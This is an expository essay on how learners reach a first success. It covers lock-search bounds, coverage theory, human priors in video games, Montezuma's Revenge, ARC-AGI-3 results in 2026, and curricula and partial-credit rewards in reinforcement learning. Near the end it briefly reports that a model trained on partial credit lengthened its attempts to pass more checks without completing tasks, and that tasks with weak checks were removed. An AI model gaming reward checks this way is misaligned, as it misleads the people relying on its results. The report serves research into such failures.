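Suppose a learner at the blind six-digit lock picks the right digit with probability 1/2 at each position. An attempt then succeeds with probability (1/2)^6 = 1/64, so the first success takes 64 tries on average.

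| Lock and learner | Tries for 6 digits | Tries for 12 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Either lock, random codes (average) | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Blind lock, no repeated codes (average) | 500,000 | 500 billion |
| Blind lock, half the probability on each right digit (average) | 64 | 4,096 |
| Lock with display, planned exploration (average) | 28 | 55 |
| Lock with display, planned exploration (at most) | 55 | 109 |

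With the prior, the number of tries still grows exponentially with length, but much more slowly. If the learner gave each right digit a probability of 0.9, even a 100-digit code would take about 38,000 tries on average.

A prior can also do harm. If the learner gives five of the six right digits a probability of one half each and the remaining one a probability of one in a million, the average rises to 32 million tries, 32 times as many as random guessing takes. If the prior rules out a right digit altogether, sampling from it never opens the lock.

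### The coverage coefficient

Coverage is how much probability a base model already gives to good answers. Foster and colleagues measure it with the coverage coefficient:

C_cov = the largest value of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over all prompts x and answers y.

Here π_ref is the base model and π* is the policy that training aims for. If π* always gives the one right answer and the base model gives it with probability p, then C_cov = 1/p, which is the average number of attempts the base model takes to succeed once.

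In their setting, π* doesn't simply maximize the reward. It maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. As a result, π* can never make an answer more than exp(R_max/β) times as likely as the base model does, where R_max is the highest possible reward. If a single answer earns R_max and all others earn nothing, the coefficient works out as

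C_cov = exp(R_max/β) / (1 − p + p · exp(R_max/β)).

With a weak penalty this is close to 1/p.

Foster and colleagues then separately count the answers that the learner submits to the verifier, called reward queries, and the samples that it draws from the model. A learner may draw many samples and submit only a few.

Active exploration, which deliberately seeks out informative answers, can reduce the number of reward queries. The theory describes each answer by d numerical features and assumes that differences in reward are a linear function of them, so the reward for one answer gives information about the rewards for others. Under this assumption, the number of reward queries needed by an algorithm called XPO grows roughly as d²/ε², where ε is the allowed shortfall from the best result. This bound doesn't depend on coverage. However, it isn't known whether XPO can run in a reasonable amount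 of time.

The number of samples does depend on coverage. In its simplified form, the main theorem gives a lower bound, up to a constant factor:

samples from the model ≥ min{C_cov, exp(R_max/β)}.

For example, suppose p is one in a million, R_max = 1 and β = 0.025. Then exp(R_max/β) = e^40, or about 2 × 10^17, while C_cov is almost exactly a million. C_cov is smaller, so the bound is about a million samples.

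A stronger penalty reduces the bound but also makes the goal less ambitious. With β = 0.1, C_cov falls to about 21,600, but even the target policy π* then gives the right answer only about 2% of the time.

In the exact theorem, the lower bound for R_max = 1 is the smallest of C_cov, e^(1/(2β)) and e^(β²d/2). In the example with β = 0.025 and d = 64,000 features, the last two are both about 485 million, so C_cov is the smallest and the bound remains a million. The theorem does not apply to a learner that submits at least an eighth as many answers as there are possible answers, which is close to brute force.

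The proof hides one good answer that the base model rarely gives. The learner can try to make that answer more likely by adjusting the model, but finding roughly the right direction of adjustment in d dimensions takes exponentially many samples. Its other option is to keep sampling from the base model until the hidden answer appears, which takes about C_cov samples.

Foster and colleagues also present an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that roughly matches the lower bound. It draws pairs of answers from the base model and checks a pair only if its features differ enough from those of pairs already checked. The number of reward queries therefore depends on d and not on C_cov, while the number of samples grows in proportion to C_cov multiplied by other factors.

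This distinction matters for the verifiability thesis because a better check affects only the reward queries. Even if the verifier were free, instant and perfect, the lower bound on samples would stay the same.

The saving in reward queries also doesn't hold in general. On a blind lock, where no code resembles another, each code would need its own feature, so d would be a million and the guarantee would be useless. Even with d = 64,000, d² is about four billion, so the guarantee helps only when coverage is much worse than in the example.

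The lower bound applies to a simplified class of models, similar to a network in which training changes only the last layer. It also assumes that the learner gets answers only from the model, so it does not apply to a learner that finds the answer in a textbook.

Foster and colleagues further assume that the learner can estimate from a partial answer's features how promising it is, which is the sort of information that the display provided. This lets them replace the coverage of whole answers with the coverage of single tokens. The learner returns to a partial answer and tries different continuations. If the base model gives each right digit of a 100-digit code a probability of one half, the relevant coefficient falls from 2^100 to 2.

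### Where coverage comes from

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask why ordinary training on text should give a base model good coverage at all. They use a more forgiving measure, the coverage profile:

Cov_N = Pr[π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N], with y drawn from π.

Here π is a policy that gives good answers and π̂ is the base model. The profile is the share of π's answers that the base model is at least N times less likely to give than π is, so a low value is good. Suppose π chooses evenly among 100 good answers, and the base model almost never gives one particular answer among them. That answer makes the coverage coefficient very large, but the profile is only 1%.

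The profile determines how well Best-of-N works. This method draws N answers and keeps the one the verifier rates best, so with a pass/fail check its success rate is pass@N. Chen and colleagues prove that with a number of draws proportional to N, the shortfall compared with π is about Cov_N. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N. For reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, they write only that some form of coverage is "thought to be necessary".

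The coverage principle is that training a model to predict the next token also tends to give it good coverage of the answers in its training data. The usual measure of prediction error, added up over a whole answer, tends to grow with the answer's length, so a simple bound based on it would require exponentially more samples for longer answers. Chen and colleagues prove that coverage can avoid this dependence on length. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the total error at the end of training grew in proportion to length, while the coverage profile did not.

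Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee better coverage, though. In the same task, the error fell steadily during training while coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than the error did.

The usual measure of error and the coverage profile can give very different results. Suppose an outcome occurs once in 1,000 cases. A training set of 500 cases has a 61% chance of not containing it, and a model that copies the observed frequencies then gives it a probability of zero. The model's error is infinite by the usual measure, but its coverage profile is only 0.001, because it neglects one case in 1,000. That low value is reassuring if the missing outcome is one of many good answers, but not if it is the only code that opens the lock.

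Chen and colleagues address this by assuming that the training data already contain correct answers with a reasonable probability. If 10% of the relevant answers in the data are correct, the error in their bound grows by a factor of ten. By the same reasoning, if only one in a million is correct, the error grows by a factor of a million and the bound is too loose to be useful. The principle therefore explains well why base models can often solve problems like those in their training text, but it gives no reason to expect them to cover solutions that the text lacks.

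### Worst cases and ordinary tasks

The average of 500,000 tries on the blind lock assumes a random code. For any particular code, some learner happens to try it first and opens the lock at once. The theorem of Foster and colleagues also describes a worst case. Any algorithm that works on every problem with a coverage coefficient up to a million needs about a million samples on at least one of them. Other problems with equally poor coverage may be much easier.

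Langford uses a lock to prove a lower bound that, taken literally, means nobody can solve really big problems. People solve them every day, so he argues that the theory needs more assumptions or different ones.

Whitehead's analysis suggests that one such assumption might be that random moves lead towards the goal at least as often as away from it. If they lead each way equally often, search time grows only linearly with the depth of the task. If they lead towards the goal more often, search time grows even more slowly. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies several structural properties that limit how much experience a random explorer needs, and connects them with standard test problems on which simple exploration has worked well.

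Some real problems resemble locks, such as factoring a large number or learning the video game Montezuma's Revenge by pressing buttons at random. Foster and Rakhlin say it is unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice, in which fields it matters, and what role it will have as more AI systems start from powerful pre-trained models.

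## How much does prior knowledge shorten the way to a first success?

We can easily calculate the value of a prior for an invented lock, but for a real task we have to measure it. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured it in people in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They redrew one video game to hide different kinds of everyday knowledge and timed how long players needed to finish each version. Every version had the same test for success.

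### One game in ten versions

The player uses the arrow keys to steer a figure across platforms and up ladders, past spikes and an angry pink creature. The figure has to pick up a key and then reach a door, which ends the game and earns the only reward, a 1. Touching the creature, landing on the spikes or falling off the bottom sends the player back to the start.

Dubey and colleagues recruited 120 players for each version through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Nobody played more than one version. The researchers told players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys but didn't explain what finishing involved. Players had up to 30 minutes and earned $1 if they succeeded.

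Six of the nine altered versions changed only the pictures:

- Meaning hidden: plain coloured blocks replaced the objects and ladders.
- Meaning reversed: the dangers looked like coins and ice cream, the ladders like fire, and the key and door like spikes and enemies.
- Objects hidden: coloured blocks covered every space on the platforms, and most of them were decoys.
- Affordances hidden: textures resembling platforms and ladders filled the empty space, so players couldn't see where they could stand or climb.
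- Similarity hidden: in addition, every platform and ladder had its own texture, so recognizing one didn't help with the next.
- All object knowledge hidden: this version combined the different kinds of masking.

The other three changed how the game behaved. In one, climbing a ladder took alternating left and right key presses. In another, a rotated screen made things fall sideways. The last reversed the arrow keys.

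| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Screen rotated | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | more than original | more than original |
| Ladders work differently | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Meaning hidden | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Affordances hidden | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
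| Meaning reversed | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Affordances and similarity hidden | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Meaning and objects hidden | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All object knowledge hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Hiding all the object knowledge made the game take about 11 times as long. Every death restarts the game, and the average player needed about four lives to finish the original and about 41 to finish the fully masked version. The rules, the reward and the shortest path to the door were the same in both versions.

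In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. This suggests that prior knowledge helped because players who recognize a key and a door can guess what earns the reward before they have received it.

Dubey and colleagues also rank the kinds of knowledge. The idea that distinct objects are worth exploring comes first, and the idea that similar-looking things behave alike comes second, both ahead of knowing what particular objects mean or allow. The times support this ranking only weakly, because the versions build on one another. Hiding affordances added 2.9 minutes to the original time, and hiding similarity as well added another 2.9. Hiding meaning added 2.5 minutes, and hiding the objects as well added another 3.4. Hiding meaning has the larger effect, however, when the increases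 are measured as multiples. It multiplied the original time by 2.4, and hiding the objects as well multiplied the resulting time by 1.8.

### Clutter, pay and dropout

A busier screen might slow people down even if they lost no useful knowledge. Dubey and colleagues tried to rule this out by testing a learning program that had no prior knowledge of keys or ladders. If a busier screen alone made the game harder, the program should have slowed down too.

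The main game was too hard for the best agents of the time, so the researchers ran the program on a much smaller one, in which a robot has to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 key inputs. Another 40 played a version with uninformative textures and needed about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. The program took about 4 million inputs with either set of textures.

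This program had a curiosity bonus, an extra reward for reaching situations it could not yet predict. A standard reinforcement learning method without the bonus did not come close to a solution in 10 million steps. In further versions of the small game, hiding meaning, objects or affordances made no significant difference to the program with the bonus, but hiding similarity nearly doubled the number of steps it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the program's convolutional network, whose design gives it a useful prior because it responds to the same visual pattern in the same way wherever the pattern appears.

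The control makes clutter a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, since a screen that is no harder for a neural network may still be harder for a person to read. The averages also measure only how long successful runs took, not how often runs failed.

Prior knowledge probably explains only part of the gap between 3,000 inputs and 4 million. That gap is more than a thousandfold, while the largest effect measured in people was about elevenfold, on a different game. Players in the fully masked version still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves the figure left, and they probably expected a game to have a goal. Some of the remaining gap may come from this knowledge and some from people learning faster from each mistake, but the experiment can't separate the two.

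Payment is another complication. One dollar for 1.8 minutes of play is about $33 an hour. So many players abandoned the fully masked version that Dubey and colleagues raised the payment to $2.25, but for 20 minutes of play that is still only $6.75 an hour. They do not report how many players quit. If the slowest players were the most likely to quit, the average for those who finished understates how long the game would take a typical person. The 30-minute limit has the same effect. Bored or careless play could instead make the average too high.

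People still finished the fully masked game, although their paths through it looked almost random and many said they could solve it only by memorizing it. Memorizing works because a death shows the player which spot to avoid, feedback that a blind lock doesn't give. Without their prior knowledge, players took longer to reach a first success, and whether that success counts as reachable depends on the time allowed. With a ten-minute limit, an average player could expect to finish the original but not the fully masked version.

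Prior knowledge can also mislead. Players took 6.1 minutes when familiar meanings were reversed, compared with 4.3 minutes when they were hidden. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in empty space and placed a princess in plain view. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

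### Montezuma's Revenge

Dubey and colleagues modelled their main game on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that learning programs played badly for years. The player explores a set of rooms full of traps, collecting keys and treasure. To earn the first reward, a key in the first room, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb up a third ladder. The chance of completing this sequence at random is the product of the chances of each action. OpenAI found that random play earns a reward only about once every half a million steps.

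In 2015, Google DeepMind's DQN learned to play dozens of Atari games from the screen image and the score. On Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 0 after 200 million frames. The game's score is an exact, instant and free check, so a poor verifier did not cause the failure.

One remedy is to reward the learner for reaching unfamiliar states, with a bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times it has been in that state. Counting works for small tasks, but in a video game almost every screen differs slightly from all earlier ones, so nearly every count would be zero.

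Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. A statistical model gives each screen a probability ρ, based on the screens seen so far. The model then learns from the current screen and gives it a new probability, ρ′. A familiar screen barely changes the model, while a new one raises its own probability a great deal relative to what it was. The estimated count, or pseudo-count, is

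N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

For example, if ρ is 1/100 and ρ′ is 2/101, the pseudo-count is 1, as if the learner had seen the screen once in 100 frames. Seeing one screen also affects the probabilities of similar screens, so a screen can count as partly familiar even if the learner has never seen that exact screen.

The bonus in their experiments was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the screen's pseudo-count. A new screen earned 0.5, a screen with a pseudo-count of 1 earned about 0.05, and one with a pseudo-count of 100 earned about 0.005. These bonuses gave the learner rewards to learn from long before it reached the key.

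Most earlier agents had scored close to zero and left most of the first level's 24 rooms unexplored. Bellemare and colleagues' agent learned to travel consistently through 15 of those rooms within 50 million frames. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, half the number DQN had used.

Nobody told this agent what a key or a skull was. The bonus works because new places in this game tend to lie on the way to more points. Seeking novelty is therefore a reasonable guess about where the rewards are, though it would not help on a blind lock.

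### Starting from the end of a demonstration

OpenAI trained a learner using one good playthrough recorded by a person. Training starts the learner near the end of the recording, for instance right in front of the key, where a single jump earns the reward. Once the learner succeeds often enough from there, training moves the starting point back a little, to halfway up the last ladder, then to the skull, then to the rope. Each time, the learner has to learn only a short new stretch, because it can already play most of what follows. Eventually it plays from the start of the game and no longer needs the recording.

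Opening a combination lock with N two-way choices by random play takes on the order of 2^N steps. A learner that starts from points taken from a demonstration has N choices to master and needs on the order of N steps for each, or N² in all. For N = 20, that is roughly 400 steps instead of a million, ignoring constant factors. In OpenAI's tests on this model task, learning time grew quadratically with the demonstration and exponentially without it.

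For Montezuma's Revenge, the two researchers recorded about 15 minutes of play worth 71,500 points. They were novices and used a tool that let them rewind the game and correct their mistakes. Training ran 1,024 copies of the game at once, and the starting point moved earlier in the recording whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the recording's score from that point on. After about 50 billion frames, the agent scored 74,500, more than any published result at the time. It had picked up extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, which the researchers hadn't known about.

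So the learner improved on the demonstration, but it didn't have to find the first success itself. The method also needs a game that can restart from any point in the recording, which is more than Karpathy's resettable condition requires.

When OpenAI made the game randomly repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, the average score fell to 10,000. The method also worked much less well on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so the researchers couldn't repeat it to check how reliable the result was.

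In *Go-Explore* (2019), Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues did without the human recording. Their program keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, restores the game to one of them and explores at random from there. Progress therefore accumulates even when no single attempt gets far from its starting point. Once the program had found good routes, they used OpenAI's backward method to train a policy on them. The policy averaged more than 43,000 points. With some extra knowledge about the game, such as which room the character was in, it averaged more than 650,000, and its best score of nearly 18 million beat the human world record. In 2020, Google DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari collection, including Montezuma's Revenge. The game has now been solved, though it took special exploration methods.

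### Games without instructions

Montezuma's Revenge has been famous for so long that anyone, or any model trained on internet text, could know how to play it. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, released in March 2026, instead uses 135 new games, 110 of them private (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and allows a few actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and each game has several levels that get progressively harder.

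The designers chose to let players rely on very general ideas, such as that objects persist, that things may fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognizable pictures of things like keys, and conventions such as green for "go". The games resemble the version of the platform game in which Dubey and colleagues hid the meaning of objects but left them visible.

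Random play rarely succeeds after the opening levels. On one game's first level, it wins once in 355 attempts. The designers accepted this for an introductory level but required later levels to withstand a million steps of random play. The best entry in a 2025 preview contest scored 12.58% with a neural network that learned which actions would change the screen. The foundation describes this entry and the runner-up as exploring as much as possible in the hope of hitting on a winning combination.

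Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. Each qualifying game is therefore solvable by some people when they first encounter it, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

At the launch, four leading language models scored between 0.10% and 0.50%. The score measures efficiency as well as success. A player who takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets a quarter of the credit for a level, and the test stops a model at five times the baseline. A model that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would still score about 4%. Scores below 1% therefore mean the models left nearly all the levels unfinished.

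ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of two models that also scored under 1%. The models often identified what an action did but failed to turn it into a general rule. They also misidentified the games as familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted actions testing the wrong ideas. The reversed pictures misled human players in the same way.

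Even a success could mislead the models. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It carried that belief into the next level and never recovered. The level counter had confirmed the win, but not which part of the model's theory had led to it.

### What changed between March and November 2026

By November, the best score was 100%. Part of the rise came from the way the organizers ran the models.

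In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the private games used for the official ranking. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the test program discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew too long, the program also dropped the oldest part.

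OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and a summary replaced the older material. On the 25 public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without new training or a better check. The screens contained the same information as before, but the model could now build on what it had learned from them.

The Decoder reported that François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted that a test may use general-purpose settings that a company offers to all its customers. The organizers now publish results for two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

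With both setups, it is possible to separate the effect of a new model from the effect of better memory:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Setup | Score on the private ranking games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | 70.3% |
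| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The 100% figure appears in ARC Prize's *Results*, and Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that it required the adapter. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the organizers' figure of 70.3% in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which many reports compare, come from different setups, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On the standard setup, the newer model, Astra, scored about 55 percentage points higher than Sol. Memory also made a large difference. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 98.6% with the adapter. With the adapter and reasoning set to "none", it still scored 96.7%.

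ARC Prize also reports that Astra wrote compact notes on where objects were, how they interacted and which steps remained in its plan, in a shorthand it invented for each game. With the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which rules out blind search as the explanation. Astra had somehow become good at working out unfamiliar rules from a few observations, which is a very valuable prior for games like these.

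Changing the program around a model can have a similar effect. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check it against everything observed so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% on the public games, reached 95.35% with no change to its weights. The public games are easier than the private ones, and the team reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Even so, the reruns alone can't plausibly explain such a large difference.

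Smaller models can do well too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on a competition leaderboard with an openly available model running offline on a single graphics processor. The agents tried short series of actions and kept files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. No weights were trained on the test games, although one selected entry used weights from earlier reinforcement learning.

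All of these systems could learn before their first win, unlike a policy gradient with a pass/fail reward. The models could learn from any action that changed the screen, and the better setups let them keep what they had learned.

Astra's skill may have come from broad improvements in reasoning or from practice on similar games. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models had already been trained, deliberately or not, on a lot of material resembling its earlier puzzles. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colour names for the numbers in a puzzle, though the prompt had not mentioned colours. The private ARC-AGI-3 games deliberately differ from the public ones, which makes memorization a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out training on large numbers of invented lookalikes. ARC Prize's account of Astra covers its play and its notes, but not its training.

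## Can training begin on a task the model has never solved?

A language model learns nothing from GRPO while all its attempts fail. Developers commonly respond by adding easier tasks that the model sometimes solves, or by giving partial credit for unfinished work. Both remedies have worked on tasks that the model had never solved, but both have also failed.

### Adding easier graphs

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) uses a path-finding puzzle on a star graph, which has a centre with several arms, each a chain of numbered nodes. The model is given a list of which nodes are connected and has to write out the path from the centre to the end of a particular arm. A 10-by-10 graph has ten arms, and each path is ten nodes long.

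The 1.5-billion-parameter model never solved a 10-by-10 graph when it trained on those graphs alone. A model that picked an arm at random and followed it without a mistake would be right one time in ten, so this model must have made mistakes in following the arms as well as in choosing them.

Prakash and Buvanesh deliberately left out one obvious remedy, which is to train the model on worked solutions first. They compared four methods of reinforcement learning:

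- A version of GRPO compares five attempts at each graph.
- VinePPO also scores the individual steps of an answer. The model writes three continuations from the point before a step and three from the point after it. The step's score is the change in the share of continuations that succeed.
- Rewarding Progress scores steps in the same way, but a helper policy writes the continuations. In the basic set-up, the helper is the base model with four tries at each one.
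- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning trains the model to get at least one of several attempts right, which should encourage it to vary its answers.

All four methods ended with a success rate of zero, even though Prakash and Buvanesh ran the two step-scoring methods about five times as long as the others. The same code worked on 3-by-3 graphs, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training.

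They then went back to the GRPO variant and changed only the training data:

| Graphs in the training data | Result on new 10-by-10 graphs |
|---|---|
| 10-by-10 only | 0% |
| 10-by-10 and 2-by-5 | not solved |
| 10-by-10 and 5-by-2 | not solved |
| 10-by-10 and 5-by-5 | about 85% |
| 5-by-5 only | about 65% |
| All four sizes | solved |

When the training data included 2-by-5 or 5-by-2 graphs, the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model learned to solve only the easy half of the data. The model's written reasoning shows why it didn't learn the hard half. On 2-by-5 graphs, which have only two arms, it got into the habit of exploring two arms and then answering, which rarely helps when there are ten. On 5-by-2 graphs, the destination is right next to the centre, so the model can look up the answer in the list without following an arm.

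A 5-by-5 graph is small enough for the model to solve occasionally, but large enough that these shortcuts don't work reliably. The model has to follow an arm to its end, return to the centre if the destination isn't there, and try another arm. The same procedure solves a 10-by-10 graph. The model that practised only on 5-by-5 graphs must have had its first success on a 10-by-10 graph without training on graphs of that size.

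It isn't always obvious in advance which easier tasks will help. Prakash and Buvanesh suggest including every available difficulty, and their mixture of all four graph sizes worked, but it included the 5-by-5 graphs. A mixture of unsuitable easy tasks might do no better than one of them. The experiments also cover only one small model and one kind of puzzle, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open how far the results carry over to mathematics or programming.

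### Credit for passing some of the tests

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) started training with partial credit instead. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for describing these factories and wrote new puzzles for it, so no model could have seen the solutions. In the main family of puzzles, the program must accept every tape that contains a particular sequence of colours and reject all others.

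A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. When Sun and colleagues trained it with GRPO and a reward of 1 for passing every test, it made no progress.

They then rewarded the model for the share of tests that its program passed. This score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, while fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. A likely reason is that some bad programs pass many tests. For example, a program that accepts every tape passes every test in which the tape should be accepted.

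After this warm-up, Sun and colleagues switched the model back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs were fully correct. Then the share rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved nearly all the puzzles. Sun and colleagues call this "grokking", a term for sudden improvement after a long period without visible progress.

Some attempts probably succeeded during the flat period. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. Even if only one program in 10,000 was fully correct, the model would have had a success about every 13 steps, or roughly 35 over the whole period. A success rate too low to see on a graph can still be high enough to train on. Sun and colleagues also found that the rise came earlier when they stored and reused successful programs, which fits the idea that a shortage of successes caused the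 delay.

Partial credit is useful for finding the first correct programs, but afterwards it can keep rewarding programs that are almost right, so the switch back to all-or-nothing reward might matter. Suppose that in a group of 16 programs, one passes every test, five pass 80%, five pass 50% and five pass 20%. If the reward is the share of tests passed, GRPO gives the correct program an advantage of about 1.8 and each of the 80% programs about 1.0, so the combined advantage of the five 80% programs is almost three times that of the correct one. With the all-or-nothing reward, the correct program gets 3.9 and each of the others gets −0.26.

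The warm-up doesn't always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a fully correct program.

Sun and colleagues also tried easier puzzles in place of the warm-up. After some basic puzzles, the model practised on one of two intermediate families, which were about equally difficult, before moving on to the main one. The model learned to solve nearly all the main puzzles after practising on puzzles that involved recognizing patterns of colours, but puzzles that involved reading the colours as digits of a number didn't help. As with the star graphs, the easier task helped only if it required a procedure that the harder task also required.

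Sun and colleagues present these results as evidence that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities, contrary to the view that it only amplifies what a base model can already do. The change from no successes in 128 attempts to nearly 100% is large. But a base model that solves a puzzle once in 1,000 attempts would still fail 128 times in a row 88% of the time, so the correct programs may have been very unlikely at the start rather than impossible. This distinction makes little practical difference, because ordinary GRPO failed from the same starting point and the warm-up made the task learnable.

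### Why some detailed scores are still zero

Prakash and Buvanesh found that detailed rewards didn't help a model that never succeeded, while Sun and colleagues found that they did. These results are compatible because the two papers calculate their scores differently.

VinePPO and Rewarding Progress score a step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success:

score of a step = (share of continuations that succeed after it) − (share that succeed before it).

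If no continuation ever succeeds, every step gets a score of 0 − 0 = 0. The method produces many scores per answer, but they all depend on the same rare event, a fully correct path.

When the reward is the share of tests passed, a program can earn some reward without passing them all. If one program passes three of ten tests and another passes six, they score 0.3 and 0.6, so GRPO can favor the second even though both fail. None of the four methods in the star-graph study gave this kind of partial credit, such as a score for the number of correct nodes in a path before the first mistake. The study therefore does not show that partial credit is useless on those graphs.

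Non-zero scores aren't always enough, however. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried Rewarding Progress with two stronger helpers, the model trained on 5-by-5 graphs and another trained on a mixture of 5-by-5 and 10-by-10 graphs. With these helpers, 50–60% of the step scores were non-zero, but the policy still never solved a 10-by-10 graph. Its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

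Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too different from the policy they were supposed to guide. A step that gives a strong helper a good chance of finishing may not help a weak policy that can't do the rest. A very strong helper can also recover from bad steps, and then good and bad steps get similar scores.

The fourth method, Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, failed for a different reason. When nearly every attempt fails, it gives the failures very large negative weights. The updates then push the policy away from its own outputs so strongly that it, too, ends up repeating characters. Prakash and Buvanesh could prevent this by keeping the policy closer to the base model, but then it learned nothing.

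### Partial credit on long computer tasks

Partial credit matters more as tasks get longer, because a long task gives a model more chances to make a mistake that spoils the final result. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks by typing commands into a Linux computer. A typical task might be to find which of hundreds of versions of a program introduced a fault, fix the fault and show that the fix works. The model could take more than 300 turns on one task.

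Many of the training tasks were too hard for the model to finish, so an all-or-nothing reward gave it zero however much it had done. Yang and colleagues had built most of the tasks with several separate checks, one for each requirement. They set the reward to

r = (number of checks passed) / 20.

They divided the number of checks passed by 20 on every task, rather than using the share of checks passed, because harder tasks tend to have more checks. Passing 10 of 20 checks on a hard task earns 0.5, while passing 2 of 4 on an easy one earns 0.1.

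Under this choice, a model that completes the median task, which has four checks, earns only 0.2, less than it earns for half-finishing the hard task. That makes sense if each check represents about the same amount of work. The tasks were designed with that aim, but Yang and colleagues say they meet it only approximately.

Before reinforcement learning, the model had already learned from successful examples and solved 49.4% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate set of 89 tasks. In the first 50 steps of reinforcement learning, the training reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.345, or from roughly five checks passed per attempt to seven, and then barely changed. The benchmark score kept improving, from between 55% and 57% for most of the first 60 steps to a best of 64.0% at step 110. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model was changing which checks it passed more than how many.

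An earlier run with an all-or-nothing reward had reached only 47.2%, but the comparison isn't fair because that run started from the weaker base model, which scored 43.8%, used different tasks, and began with an untrained critic, the second network that estimates how well an attempt is going. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results on a harder benchmark don't separate the effect of the reward from the effects of the training tasks and their measures to stabilize training. The study is good evidence that partial credit can be part of a successful method on long tasks, but it provides little evidence of how much partial credit contributes.

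Partial credit also gives a model new ways to earn reward without completing the task. In experiments with a smaller model, Yang and colleagues saw attempts grow longer as the model tried to pass more checks. They also removed training tasks whose checks were too weak to establish that the goal had been met.

### When one success is enough

In all these experiments, the aim was a policy that succeeds reliably, but an open problem in mathematics needs only one valid proof. Learning from successes on the problem itself therefore comes too late to help, and anything that makes the first success more likely must come from elsewhere.

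If a problem has a graded score, help can come from earlier, worse solutions. AlphaEvolve, for example, has language models modify the best solutions found so far. In its hexagon-packing problem, a first valid solution is easy to find because the 11 small hexagons fit easily into an outer hexagon that is far larger than necessary. The score is the size of the outer hexagon, which the system can then reduce gradually.

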